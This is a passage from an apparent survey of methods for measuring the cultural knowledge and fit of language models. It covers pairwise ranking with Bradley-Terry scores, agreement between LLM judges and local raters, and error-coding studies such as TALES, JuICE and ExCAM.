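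Across the 21 models, accuracy at labelling norms barely correlated with the rate of harmful responses to the false statements (0.09). Six Llama and Mistral models labelled at least 97% of norms correctly, yet 40% to 42% of their responses to the false statements counted as harmful. GPT-4.1 had the lowest labelling accuracy, 77.1%, partly because it called so many universal norms local, but its harmful rate of 38.3% was lower than those of the six models.

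With so few models, that figure is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.50, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. The six best labellers also come from only two model families, which makes them less informative than six unrelated models would be. The data do rule out using labelling accuracy as a dependable substitute for the fourth task.

The contrast is largest for universal norms. The three Llama models labelled at most 0.5% of these norms as local, but gave harmful responses to 71% to 74% of the statements that presented them as local. Taken at face value, these results show unused knowledge, since the models classify a norm correctly and then accept a claim that contradicts the classification.

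Some of those claims may not be clearly false, however. For example, the statement "In Danish culture, torturing a prisoner is considered wrong" would present a universal norm as Danish, but it is also true, so a model that called it accurate would not obviously have misled anyone. The statement would be false if it said the norm was unique to Denmark. GPT-5.5 was instructed to write statements that present a norm as unique to a culture or as originating there, but also to make the errors subtle, which makes ambiguous wording likely. Models rarely had trouble with the clearer opposite case, in which a statement imposes a local norm on everyone, with harmful rates from 1.8% to 17.1%.

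The judge had an advantage over the tested models because its instructions described the error in each statement. Liang and colleagues had two judges from other companies repeat a sample of the verdicts, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This makes favouritism by GPT-5.5 less likely, but it doesn't show whether the statements were ambiguous, because GPT-5.5 wrote all of them.

In the fourth task, the model judges a statement, although Liang and colleagues describe the task as a test of behaviour. Arif and colleagues instead asked for advice when they built CultureLens. A model that wrongly accepts a claim about Denmark might still give a Danish user good advice.

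### Finding an answer without a list

A lower score in an open format than in a closed one does not by itself show that a model lacks cultural knowledge, because generating an answer is harder than choosing between given ones. An Indonesian who has sung the same song at every flag ceremony since primary school might also need a list of titles to remember what it is called. *To Generate or Discriminate?* (Pandey, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice between the two formats as a question of how to measure cultural alignment.

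Neither study reports how much people's scores drop when the options are removed. Suppose Indonesians got 98% of Putri and colleagues' questions right with options and 90% without. Eight of the 15 points GPT-4 Turbo lost would then be a drop that people show too, and only the other seven would need an explanation specific to the model. Putri and colleagues had five people answer each question, but only with the options shown. Uzor and colleagues report no human scores in either format, so we don't know how many Igbo speakers could explain the kola nut in four sentences well enough to satisfy the study's linguist.

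## Pairwise judgments

In some of the tests described so far, a model chose between two options, such as the two courses of action in GYROval, and its choices are evidence of its own leanings. When a person or an LLM judge chooses between two models' replies instead, the choices are evidence of how well the models' writing suits the chooser.

Raters tend to find pairwise comparisons easy. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) had workers across India judge model replies on their phones. Most of those asked for feedback found it easier to pick the better of two replies than to score one, because scoring meant examining every aspect of the reply and searching the web to check for invented facts.

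### From choices to a ranking

To rank many models, researchers have to combine thousands of choices between pairs. They usually do this with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a strength *s* and assumes that:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose raters prefer model A to model B in 20 of 30 comparisons, and B to C in 20 of 30. A is then twice as strong as B, and B twice as strong as C, so their strengths are 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has compared A with C, but the formula predicts that A would win 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the time.

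Now suppose raters do compare A with C, and A wins only 18 times out of 30. No set of strengths produces win rates of 67% for A over B, 67% for B over C and 60% for A over C. The usual fitting method is to find the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Here, those are the strengths whose predicted total wins match each model's actual total (38, 30 and 22). They are about 1.44, 1 and 0.69, and they predict win rates of 59%, 59% and 68% for the same three pairs.

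A still ranks first, but the fit gives each model a single strength, so it can't represent C doing better against A than against the weaker B. Perhaps A knows more facts but gets local manners wrong, and raters notice this only when they see its reply beside C's.

Ties usually count as half a win for each side. Many leaderboards convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where doubling a strength adds about 120 points.

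### What pooling hides

Suppose 100 people in each of two communities choose between reply X and reply Y. In the first community 80 prefer X, and in the second 20 do. Pooling the votes gives each reply 100, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns X and Y equal strength, as it would if nobody had a preference. If the model is fitted to each community separately, X is four times as strong as Y in the first and a quarter as strong in the second.

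Unequal vote shares make this worse. If the first community casts three quarters of the votes, X wins 65% of all votes (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), and the larger group's taste appears in the ranking as general quality.

Averages over languages can hide just as much. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CultureSynth*, compared 14 models with a baseline, Gemma2-27B, on 4,149 cultural questions in seven languages. An LLM judge, ChatGPT-4o-Latest, read both replies alongside a reference answer and named a winner or a tie. The researchers then calculated:

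net win rate = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's net win rate against Gemma was +46.2% in Spanish and −37.4% in Arabic, so its average of +4.6% doesn't mean the two models were about equally good in every language. A net win rate also doesn't show how many comparisons were ties. In 100 comparisons, +20% could mean 60 wins and 40 losses or 20 wins and 80 ties. All the models tested are now old, so these figures don't describe current ones.

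Pairwise votes can show how communities' preferences differ only if researchers know who voted. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., 2026) describes a public website run by the French government, where visitors type any prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. By 7 February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, which feed a Bradley-Terry ranking. Visitors don't need an account, and the site doesn't record their age, their education or where they live. About 89% of the prompts are in French, but a vote from Dakar or Montreal would count towards the same ranking as one from Marseille.

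The voters also select themselves. Termignon and colleagues expect them to be more interested in AI than the general public, and the site is popular in schools and universities. Collecting more votes reduces random error but doesn't make the voters more representative.

The ranking pools judgments across topics as well as people. Culture and cultural geography account for 5.4% of the topic labels on prompts, compared with 17.7% for science and technology. A model could therefore rank highly with French speakers even if it handled French customs badly.

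### Replies that are too alike

Knowing where voters live helps little if the replies they compare don't differ in ways that matter to them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both replies are secular, neither group can show this preference, and their votes reflect some other difference, such as tone.

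Researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. One was Llama 3.3 70B's standard reply, and the researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. They scored people's choices on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map and found wide variation within every country, so even separate national rankings would hide disagreement.

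The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expression side, and they matched only 41% of the human scores. The calculation counts people as matched even if they are more secular than every model, which raises the figure. But it leaves out the cases in which people chose Llama's standard reply, so it doesn't show how many were content with what models normally write.

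This uniformity affects any study that gets its candidate replies by sampling a model repeatedly. On average, 15% of sets of four such replies included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a model for four replies "that represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

Community Alignment is a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons between deliberately varied replies, collected from people in five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so researchers can tell whether opinion on a set was evenly split or nearly unanimous. However, varying the replies deliberately may make values seem more important to people's choices than they are when a model answers normally.

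### What the rater is asked

Asking which reply is "better" lets raters choose their own criteria. A woman in Osaka may prefer a reply because it rejects a custom that most people around her follow. Her vote is good evidence of what she wants from an assistant but poor evidence of what is customary in Japan.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The raters judged that models trained on data derived from national survey answers gave more typical replies than the comparison models. Asking what is typical suits claims about a population, but people describing their compatriots may fall back on stereotypes. *PLURAL* also used only the 36 prompts on which automatic scores for the two models differed most, so the result probably overstates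 how often people would notice a difference.

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had native speakers judge cultural appropriateness instead. The speakers ranked nine models' replies to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture from most to least appropriate and scored each reply from 1 to 10. Ranking nine replies gives the result of all 36 possible pairs, and the scores show whether the top-ranked reply was good.

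Guo and colleagues paired the highest-scoring reply to each question with the lowest-scoring one and trained smaller models to prefer the better reply. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on the Chinese questions rose from 3.78 to 4.88 out of 10. Training on these pairs usually helped more than training on larger sets of general preferences. GPT-4o scored the replies rather than native speakers, but its scores had correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' in a separate check. It could compare each reply with a human-written answer, which probably made scoring much easier.

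The main group of raters had only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese members. When other native speakers scored a sample of the replies, their scores agreed closely with the original ones. That makes careless rating unlikely, but two Arab raters can't represent the range of customs from Morocco to Oman.

### LLM judges and local people

Watts and colleagues tested how far an LLM judge can replace local raters. In 2024 they collected replies from 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts per language, half of them about culture. One asked why, in Telugu tradition, a woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child. Three people judged each pair or single reply, and GPT-4 judged the same material. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa:

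| | People with one another | People with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, cultural prompts | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pairwise, other prompts | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Direct scores, cultural prompts | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Direct scores, other prompts | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 agreed less with people on cultural prompts in both pairwise comparison and direct scoring, but the levels of agreement among people suggest different reasons. In pairwise comparison, agreement among people also fell, by 0.07, so much of GPT-4's drop of 0.11 may come from questions that leave more room for taste. In direct scoring, agreement among people fell by only 0.02 while GPT-4's agreement with them fell by 0.13, which suggests a weakness in GPT-4 as a judge.

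The 30 models ranged from GPT-4o to small models that wrote poor Indian-language text, so many pairs had an obvious winner. The higher agreement figures for pairwise comparison therefore do not prove that GPT-4 understood Indian culture better in that format. Agreement would probably be lower for two strong models that differed only in how accurately they described a custom.

CultureSynth has no comparable check against local people. It repeats the evaluation with a second judge, Qwen3-32B, and the two judges gave the same verdict 85.05% of the time on average. The paper concludes that its results are largely independent of the judge.

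This is raw agreement, however, and many of the contests were one-sided. Llama 3.2 1B had a net win rate of −96.4% against Gemma, so two judges that picked winners at random at that rate would still agree about 96% of the time. If there are no ties and both judges have the same net win rate *n*, then:

chance agreement = (1 + n²) / 2

Chance agreement averages about 76% over the 14 models, which would make kappa only (0.85 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or roughly 0.4. Ties would lower chance agreement and raise kappa, but the paper's net win rates don't show how many there were.

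Even perfect agreement between judges wouldn't show that local people would agree with them. Two judges that always chose the longer reply would agree every time. Language models learn from overlapping text, so they can easily have the same gaps in knowledge and favour the same style. Native speakers checked samples of the questions and reference answers in CultureSynth, but the paper reports no such check of the verdicts. Language models also wrote the reference answers, drawing on sources such as Wikipedia, so these may omit undocumented customs too.

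ChatGPT-4o-Latest was both a judge and the top-ranked model, with a net win rate of 76.3%. Watts and colleagues had found that GPT-4's average rank was 1.4 places higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. Qwen3-32B also ranked ChatGPT-4o-Latest first, so self-preference alone is unlikely to explain the lead, but the two judges may share a bias towards the same style.

### Winning without being right

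The winner of a pair may be wrong, as with the two replies about the Indonesian present. In a study by Watts and colleagues, when people had marked both replies in a pair as containing invented information, human raters still picked a winner in 53% of cases and GPT-4 did so in 87%.

Allowing ties helps raters who have no preference, as the neutral option did for GPT-4o in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. But a tie can mean that both replies are good or both are bad. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask whether each reply is acceptable, or collect scores as Guo and colleagues did.

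Local raters may not know which reply is right either. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers whether they knew the answers to the study's questions without looking them up. They said yes for 96% of the questions about Chinese social norms but for only 17% of those about specifically Japanese things, such as works or places. On questions like the Japanese ones, a rater who doesn't look up the answer can judge little except how convincing each reply sounds.

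Style can therefore decide the vote. In the Indian study, both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer reply, people slightly more so. Termignon and colleagues warn that confident or conversational replies, and those with more emojis, may also have an advantage on their site. Some of these preferences are legitimate, since a longer reply may explain more and people in that culture may expect a friendly tone, but the votes alone don't show when this is the case.

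In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) found a strong preference for a model's writing in a task that depends on interpretation. They asked people in 14 language groups to write one-sentence morals for summaries of novels, and had GPT-4o do the same while imagining it was from the relevant country. For a Dutch crime novel, one English-speaking participant wrote, "Trust your gut, you may be right." GPT-4o's English moral was that justice sometimes requires bending the rules to protect loved ones.

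Other readers then made more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals for five of the stories. They slightly preferred human morals from their own culture to those from elsewhere. But they preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison, even when the human author shared their background and had read the same story.

Wu and Piper suggest that readers may have liked GPT-4o's fluency, but they did not test this. GPT-4o's instructions may also have helped, since they asked for values widely accepted in the country, and such morals are hard to object to. Wu and Piper had replaced about 12% of the human morals because they resembled a model's output too closely. This was a sensible precaution against participants using AI, but if readers like how models write, it may have removed some of the human morals most likely to be chosen.

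Each reader judged morals in only one language, so the readers could not see how similar GPT-4o's morals were across languages. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, its morals for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for people's. GPT-4o could therefore win the comparisons in every language with much the same moral. To detect this, researchers have to compare a model's texts with one another, as Bhatt and Diaz did with stories.

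### When pairwise and direct scores disagree

Rankings can also differ between pairwise comparison and direct scoring. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, tested six models on Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. They measured the quality of the language, not cultural fit, but the same problem could arise in cultural tests. Here are the results for the two leading models:

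| | Mistral-7B | YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, pairwise: wins, losses, ties | 18, 0, 16 | 16, 0, 20 |
| LLM judges, pairwise: share of wins | 52.9% | 44.4% |
| LLM judges, direct score out of 5 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| Native speakers, direct score out of 5 | 2.52 | 3.28 |

In pairwise comparisons, the LLM judges ranked Mistral first, while native speakers scored YandexGPT highest. Arabov and Khaybullina suggest that the judges may have favoured longer texts when comparing pairs, but did not control for length.

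Mistral's pairwise lead over the other model is weaker than it looks. Neither model lost a comparison, so any direct comparison between them must have been a tie. Mistral leads only because it beat weaker models slightly more often. If ties count as half a win, the gap shrinks to 76% against 72%, which is negligible with about 35 comparisons per model.

The choice of judge explains more of the disagreement than the format does. When the same LLM judges scored texts directly, they gave the two models almost the same scores. Native speakers saw a clear difference, which was statistically significant for grammar, coherence and language correctness even with only 11 texts per model. The LLM judges' scores for language correctness did not correlate significantly with native speakers' scores. Bashkir speakers would also have to compare the same texts in pairs to isolate the effect of the format.

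## Coding errors in long answers

Error coding identifies what is wrong with a text, whereas a pairwise vote records only which text a reader preferred. Readers mark each faulty stretch of words (a span), categorise it and usually explain the fault. Other readers then check the marks, and the researchers measure how often the two groups agree. Studies skip or change some of these steps, which affects what their error counts mean.

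### Where the categories come from

Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, built their categories from readers' complaints. They had GPT-4 write English stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life, mostly set in particular Indian towns and cities. Nine people discussed the stories in small groups and another 15 commented on them individually. The team sorted the comments under 18 labels and merged these into seven categories:

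| Category | What a reader objected to |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Khakhra, a ready-to-eat snack from Gujarat, appears as a freshly cooked breakfast |
| Unlikely scenario | Colourful decorations fill the streets of Pune for one wedding |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is "a staple in every South Indian household" |
| Oversimplification | A story set in Kolkata mentions "Kolkata fish curry" instead of a particular dish |
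| Factual error | The desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt has the title "Phuphaji", which means an uncle by marriage |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is "Father Thomas" |

Bhagat and colleagues chose not to calculate agreement at this stage. They expected readers to interpret the stories differently, and resolved differences in coding through discussion. That is reasonable for finding out what kinds of fault exist, because one clear example is enough to justify a category. But a count of faults means little unless a second reader would mark roughly the same ones.

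### Thin and thick errors

A coder can check on a map where the desert begins, but can't look up how much filter coffee makes a cliché. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) trace this difference to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description of a wink records that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the person meant by it. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz applied the idea to the study of cultures, arguing that researchers have to interpret an action in its social context because the same wink could be a secret signal, a flirtation or a parody.

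Qadri and colleagues applied the distinction to AI-generated images. In workshops, 37 people from India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka judged pictures made from prompts they had written about their own cultures. Their comments fell under five headings. Incorrectness is the thinnest, since there is only one Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka and a picture either shows its shape or doesn't. Missingness is the absence of expected things, such as beaches in pictures of an island. Specificity is whether a detail, such as the Marathi style of wearing a sari, belongs to the right group. Coherence is whether things go together. One Pakistani participant objected to women wearing jewellery at a press club, where women go to protest. Connotation is what a picture suggests. Many Pakistani men have beards, but giving every man a beard repeats a Western stereotype.

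Participants sometimes disagreed. One Pakistani participant wanted pictures of women to show traditional dress because only a small minority dress otherwise, while another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society". Qadri and colleagues therefore recommend that raters discuss such cases as well as scoring them alone. Discussion helps when someone lacks a fact, as when participants learned how other regions celebrate the holiday Nauroz. But it can also draw people towards the most confident speaker's view, so it makes sense to record individual judgments first, as this study did.

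### What readers marked in stories set in India

For the main part of their study, Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 native speakers from 71 places in India. The speakers read 540 stories in English and 13 other languages, written by six models that are now old, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They marked 2,925 faults, an average of 5.42 per story, and found at least one in 88% of the stories.

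The 108 readers each received five stories set in a place they knew well, so only one person read each of the 540 stories. The 88% is therefore the share of stories in which a single reader, who had been looking for faults, found at least one. The study had no stories by Indian writers for comparison, so it is unclear how many faults the same readers would have found in those.

Counting faults can also favour stories with little cultural detail. Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest faults per story, 3.5, compared with 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its stories also contained the fewest culturally specific items, such as dishes, garments and rituals, with an average of 46 compared with Gemini's 87. Readers objected to 8.6% of these items in Llama's stories and 4.5% in Gemini's, so Gemini's items were more accurate.

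Adding different kinds of fault together is misleading. Stories in the languages with the least online text had about four times as many faults as stories in English, but most of the increase came from linguistic errors. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story to 0.4, probably because these stories mentioned fewer local things.

The number of faults is also a poor measure of how a story comes across as a whole. It correlates only weakly (−0.27) with readers' ratings of how relatable the story was. One serious fault may matter more than five small ones, and a count of faults leaves out what a story gets right.

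Bhagat and colleagues then turned the marked faults into 1,683 standalone questions. On average, the six models correctly answered 77% of the questions in English and 60% of those in Indian languages. Many of the faults therefore did not come from a lack of information.

### Adding a second reader

*JuICE* (2026), a dataset published in May, includes the cross-check that the Indian study lacked. It has 1,050 responses, 150 for each of seven combinations of country and language. The American responses are in English, and those for South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh are in both English and the main local language. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and a large Qwen3 model wrote the responses to prompts asking for stories, creative ideas and practical advice. Another model then corrected the grammar so that simple mistakes would not dominate the results.

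Two native speakers, from a pool of 44, read each response separately. They marked faulty spans, said whether each fault was cultural or linguistic, explained it and rated how serious it was. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same marking. In a second stage, each person checked the other's marks, and both checked the models' marks. After merging marks that referred to the same problem, the researchers had 7,470 error spans. The categories build on those of Qadri and colleagues:

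| Category | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | An Indonesian term for soy milk that actually means soybeans |
| Implicit linguistic error | Thick | "Nailed It!" as encouragement for Korean students, who would expect a Korean phrase such as "Hwaiting!" |
| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | A degree in environmental science at an Indonesian university that doesn't offer one |
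| Cultural incoherence | Thick | Making traditional snacks as an activity in an educational garden |
| Cultural specificity error | Thick | Treating "religious activities" and Islamic study as the same thing in Indonesia |
| Cultural connotation error | Thick | The scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, when many Indonesians associate it with spirits and death |
| Cultural missingness | Thick | A list of Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism or Confucianism |
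| Logical error | Neither | A "watch sticker" for keeping time in an exam |

Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.1 and 39.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, so people focused relatively more on fit, tone and connotation. But Gemini probably found at least as many thick errors as a single annotator did, because in the first stage it marked an average of 4.85 errors per response, while people marked 2.26.

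These shares also depend on how the errors were sorted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than the annotators, assigned the eight categories, using the written explanations. Its agreement with a human coder (kappa 0.56) was close to that between two humans (0.59), so the categories are hard to separate even for people. For example, the error of the missing religions counts as thick, but anyone could find it by checking the list against the six religions that Indonesia officially recognises.

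### Errors on which readers disagreed

The published data include an error only if everyone who checked it agreed. Like CulturalBench's four-out-of-five rule, this removes the contested cases, where plausible variation is most likely.

Suppose 60% of Indonesians would object to a phrase that one of the models marked. Two randomly chosen Indonesians would both object only 36% of the time (0.6²), so the phrase would usually drop out of the data. A phrase that 95% would object to would stay in 90% of the time. If the researchers kept every vote, they could use statistical models of disagreement to estimate from the split how widely people share an objection.

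Annotators seem to disagree more about thick errors. They upheld 64% of one another's marks on the American responses, where 69.7% of the marked errors were thick, and 87% on the Bengali responses, where 36.1% were. However, the groups of annotators also differed in other ways, including gender. Nine of the ten Koreans were women and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Most annotators in both countries were under 25.

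Annotators upheld 84% to 93% of the models' marks, a higher rate than for one another's marks in every combination of country and language. The models may have marked less debatable errors. But the annotators also saw the reason for each mark, and a fluent explanation can persuade someone to accept an error they would not have noticed. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two people independently marking the same words.

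### When two spans count as the same

The *JuICE* researchers then tested ten newer or smaller models as judges, which had to find the errors in the same responses. A judge rarely marks exactly the same words as the reference, so the score depends on how much the two spans overlap:

overlap = words in both spans / words in either span

Suppose a judge marks a span of 10 words, the true span has 6, and the two spans share 3. Together they cover 10 + 6 − 3 = 13 words, so the overlap is 3/13, or 0.23, which counts as a match because the threshold is 0.2. If they shared only 2 words, the overlap would be 2/14, or 0.14, and the judge would get no credit.

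The rule allows spans to start and end in different places but penalizes large differences in length. A judge that marked a 40-word sentence containing the whole 6-word error would score 6/40, or 0.15, which is below the 0.2 threshold. The rule also ignores the judge's reason, so a judge that objected to the spelling of "jasmine" could get credit for identifying a problem with its connotation. The researchers chose 0.2 because it best matched the verdicts of a model that did compare reasons, though the match was imperfect, with an average F1 of 0.79.

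F1 combines precision and recall as VeriScore does, but here precision is the share of the judge's marks that match a known error, and recall is the share of known errors that the judge finds. These were the results for four of the judges in May 2026:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
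| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Even the best judge missed almost half of the known errors, and more than half of its marks matched no known error. Some of those marks may have been reasonable objections that no one had raised or that the annotators had disagreed about, so its true precision is probably higher.

The top two judges may also have had an advantage, because earlier Gemini and GPT models had helped to find the reference errors. On errors that people had found, no judge had a recall above 0.48. The best F1 on this subset was 0.26, but this understates the judges' performance, because genuine errors that only the models had found were counted as false positives.

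The six best judges had recall of 0.36 to 0.72 for explicit linguistic errors and 0.38 to 0.69 for cultural inaccuracies, but only 0.19 to 0.31 for cultural missingness. The method may be partly responsible, because missing content has no words to mark. If an answer leaves religions out of a list, a person might mark the end of the list while the judge marks the sentence that introduces it. The two spans then don't overlap, even though the person and the judge found the same problem.

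In a second test, judges only had to decide whether a given sentence contained an error. Missingness again had the lowest recall, 0.10 to 0.31, so exact span boundaries are less likely to explain the result. But a judge can still attach an omission to the sentence before or after the one the annotator chose.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy in the sentence test was 85%, only slightly above the roughly 82% that a judge would have scored by never flagging an error. That baseline is high because Gemini's precision and recall imply that only about 18% of the sentences contained an error.

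The judges found more errors when they were given definitions and examples of the categories. Gemma's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39, with a larger gain for thick errors than for thin ones. But its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, and its F1 barely changed. F1 fell slightly for both Gemini models tested. The definitions and examples seem to have made the judges more likely to flag something as an error, but not much better at telling real errors from false alarms.

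Scores for different countries are not comparable either. Averaged over 14 judges, F1 was 0.42 for responses in Bengali and 0.21 for American ones. The Bengali score is probably higher because those responses contained many ordinary language errors, which are easier to find, and not because models understand Bangladesh better than the United States.

### Checking claims instead

*JuICE* also tried to find the errors with claim checking, adapting the method used for CaLMQA. The adapted method extracted 15,134 cultural claims from the responses and counted each unsupported claim as an error. Measured against the annotations, it had an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia as the source and 0.12 with Google Search.

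Wikipedia did not support 73% of the claims, often because it had no entry on the subject, so the program flagged too many. With Google Search, only 20% were unsupported, and the program flagged too few. In one response, for example, search results confirmed that *han* is a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow. Each fact in the passage was correct, but Korean readers objected that it misused the concept by tying *han* to mourning at funerals, when its meaning is much broader.

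The comparison is somewhat unfair to claim checking because the reference errors appear to include linguistic ones, which a search for cultural evidence could not find. Even so, claim checking had a precision of at most 0.20, so at least four out of five errors it reported did not match any error that people had accepted.

### A metric trained on planted errors

In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to find cultural errors, which claim checkers and general LLM judges were not trained to do. They borrowed the format from translation, where reviewers mark each error, categorise it and deduct points according to its severity. ExCAM deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so a text with two minor errors and one major error scores −7.

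To train such a metric, Leiter and colleagues took about 19,000 correct question-and-answer pairs from nine existing datasets, including BLEnD, CulturalBench and CaLMQA, and created about 20,000 faulty ones. For some, they substituted a wrong answer, such as naming Christmas the most important family holiday in China. For others, a language model inserted the error. Three annotators checked 80 of these inserted errors in English, and all three accepted 94% of them as at least partly valid.

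The best version of ExCAM was 80% accurate at detecting whether a text contained an error, on a test set in which about half the texts did. On a smaller sample, it outscored GPT-5 by more than ten points, though GPT-5 did better on the texts from CaLMQA.

That 80% isn't comparable with the F1 of 0.51 in the other study. ExCAM only had to detect whether a text contained an error, not where, and random guessing would have scored 50%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones models make on their own.

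Errors are also rarer in ordinary text, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. ExCAM detected 72% of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 13% of the correct ones. If those rates held for 100 sentences of which 18 contained errors, as in the sentence test above, it would correctly flag about 13 sentences and wrongly flag about 11.

Some of the training data also label less common answers as errors. On one survey question, the most common Malaysian answer was "Not too well", so a model that answers "Not well at all" on behalf of a Malaysian is marked as making a major error, even though many Malaysians may have given that answer. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that ExCAM may favour majority opinions.

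### Listing what a good answer contains

Marking spans works poorly for omissions, but researchers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what an answer should include. Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, did this in August for Saudi dialect. Native speakers wrote 31 questions about everyday expressions and customs, and split each correct answer into separate points with different weights. These positive criteria were the same for every model and were fixed before anyone saw a response. The experts then read each response and added negative criteria, with penalties, for errors that the model had introduced:

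score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) / points available

One question is about what a friend means by a phrase that literally says "may God whiten your face". The phrase is a warm compliment or thanks, rooted in the idea of honour, and has nothing to do with skin colour. Suppose the rubric gives five points for the meaning, three for the link to honour and two for an example. A model that explains only the meaning scores 50%. A second model gives the same explanation but adds that the phrase praises pale skin, so it loses four points and scores 10%. Both models left out the same things, so the second scores lower only because it also misled the user. A model that gave only the skin-colour reading would score −40%.

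The experts recorded 466 errors in the responses of four models, and assigned each to one of nine types:

| Error type | What it means | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous framing | Misleading or unclear without being false, including the wrong register | 174 |
| Omission | Leaves out something the answer needs | 84 |
| Irrelevant addition | Adds material that doesn't help to answer the question | 63 |
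| Hallucination | Invents a term, origin or meaning, or confidently states something false | 52 |
| Formatting | Presentation that makes the answer hard to read | 47 |
| Language mixing | Slips into formal Arabic or English where dialect was required | 21 |
| Cultural misattribution | Credits a custom or term to the wrong place or group | 16 |
| Instruction violation | Doesn't do what the question asked | 8 |
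| Rendering failure | Garbled text or broken Arabic script | 1 |

Ambiguous framing accounts for 37% of the errors and hallucination for only 11%. But ambiguous framing is a broad category that relies heavily on the scorer's judgment, and Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues did not test whether two scorers would apply it the same way.

Kimi K3 averaged 53.1%, GPT-5.6 52.6%, Gemini 3.7 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 42.7%. With 31 questions and widely varying results, each average has a standard error of about three to six points, so the top three can't be reliably ranked. Scores are low partly because the experts revised or dropped questions that a model had answered perfectly.

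The number of errors a model made did not predict how badly it did on its worst question. GPT-5.6 made the fewest errors, 103, but had the worst result on any single question, −44.8%.

### LLM judges in five African communities

An LLM judge's performance in one community may be a poor guide to its performance in another. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) compared five LLM judges with 19 local raters from the Hausa, Luo, Kikuyu, AmaXhosa and Xichangana communities. The raters read 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes, generated by models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. They marked details that did or did not fit their culture and scored each story from 0 to 100.

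In group discussions, the raters described eight ways in which stories went wrong:

- **Substitution:** sadza, a Zimbabwean food, turned up in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories.
- **Hallucination:** one story described umxhentso, an AmaXhosa dance, as a food.
- **Norm violation:** a character wore a hat in a hospital, which a Xichangana rater considered disrespectful.
- **Register conflation:** stories for readers in Mozambique used Brazilian-sounding Portuguese.
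- **Forced insertion:** a Kikuyu name appeared in a story whose other details came from elsewhere.
- **Omission:** one AmaXhosa rater read "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".
- **Stereotyping:** stories or pictures reduced a community to a few repeated images.
- **Cross-modal inconsistency:** the text and the picture gave conflicting cultural cues.

The judges gave scores on the same scale as the raters. The table compares how well the raters agreed with one another (1 is perfect agreement) with how well the judges' scores correlated with the raters' average:

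| Community | Agreement among raters | Correlation of the five judges with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

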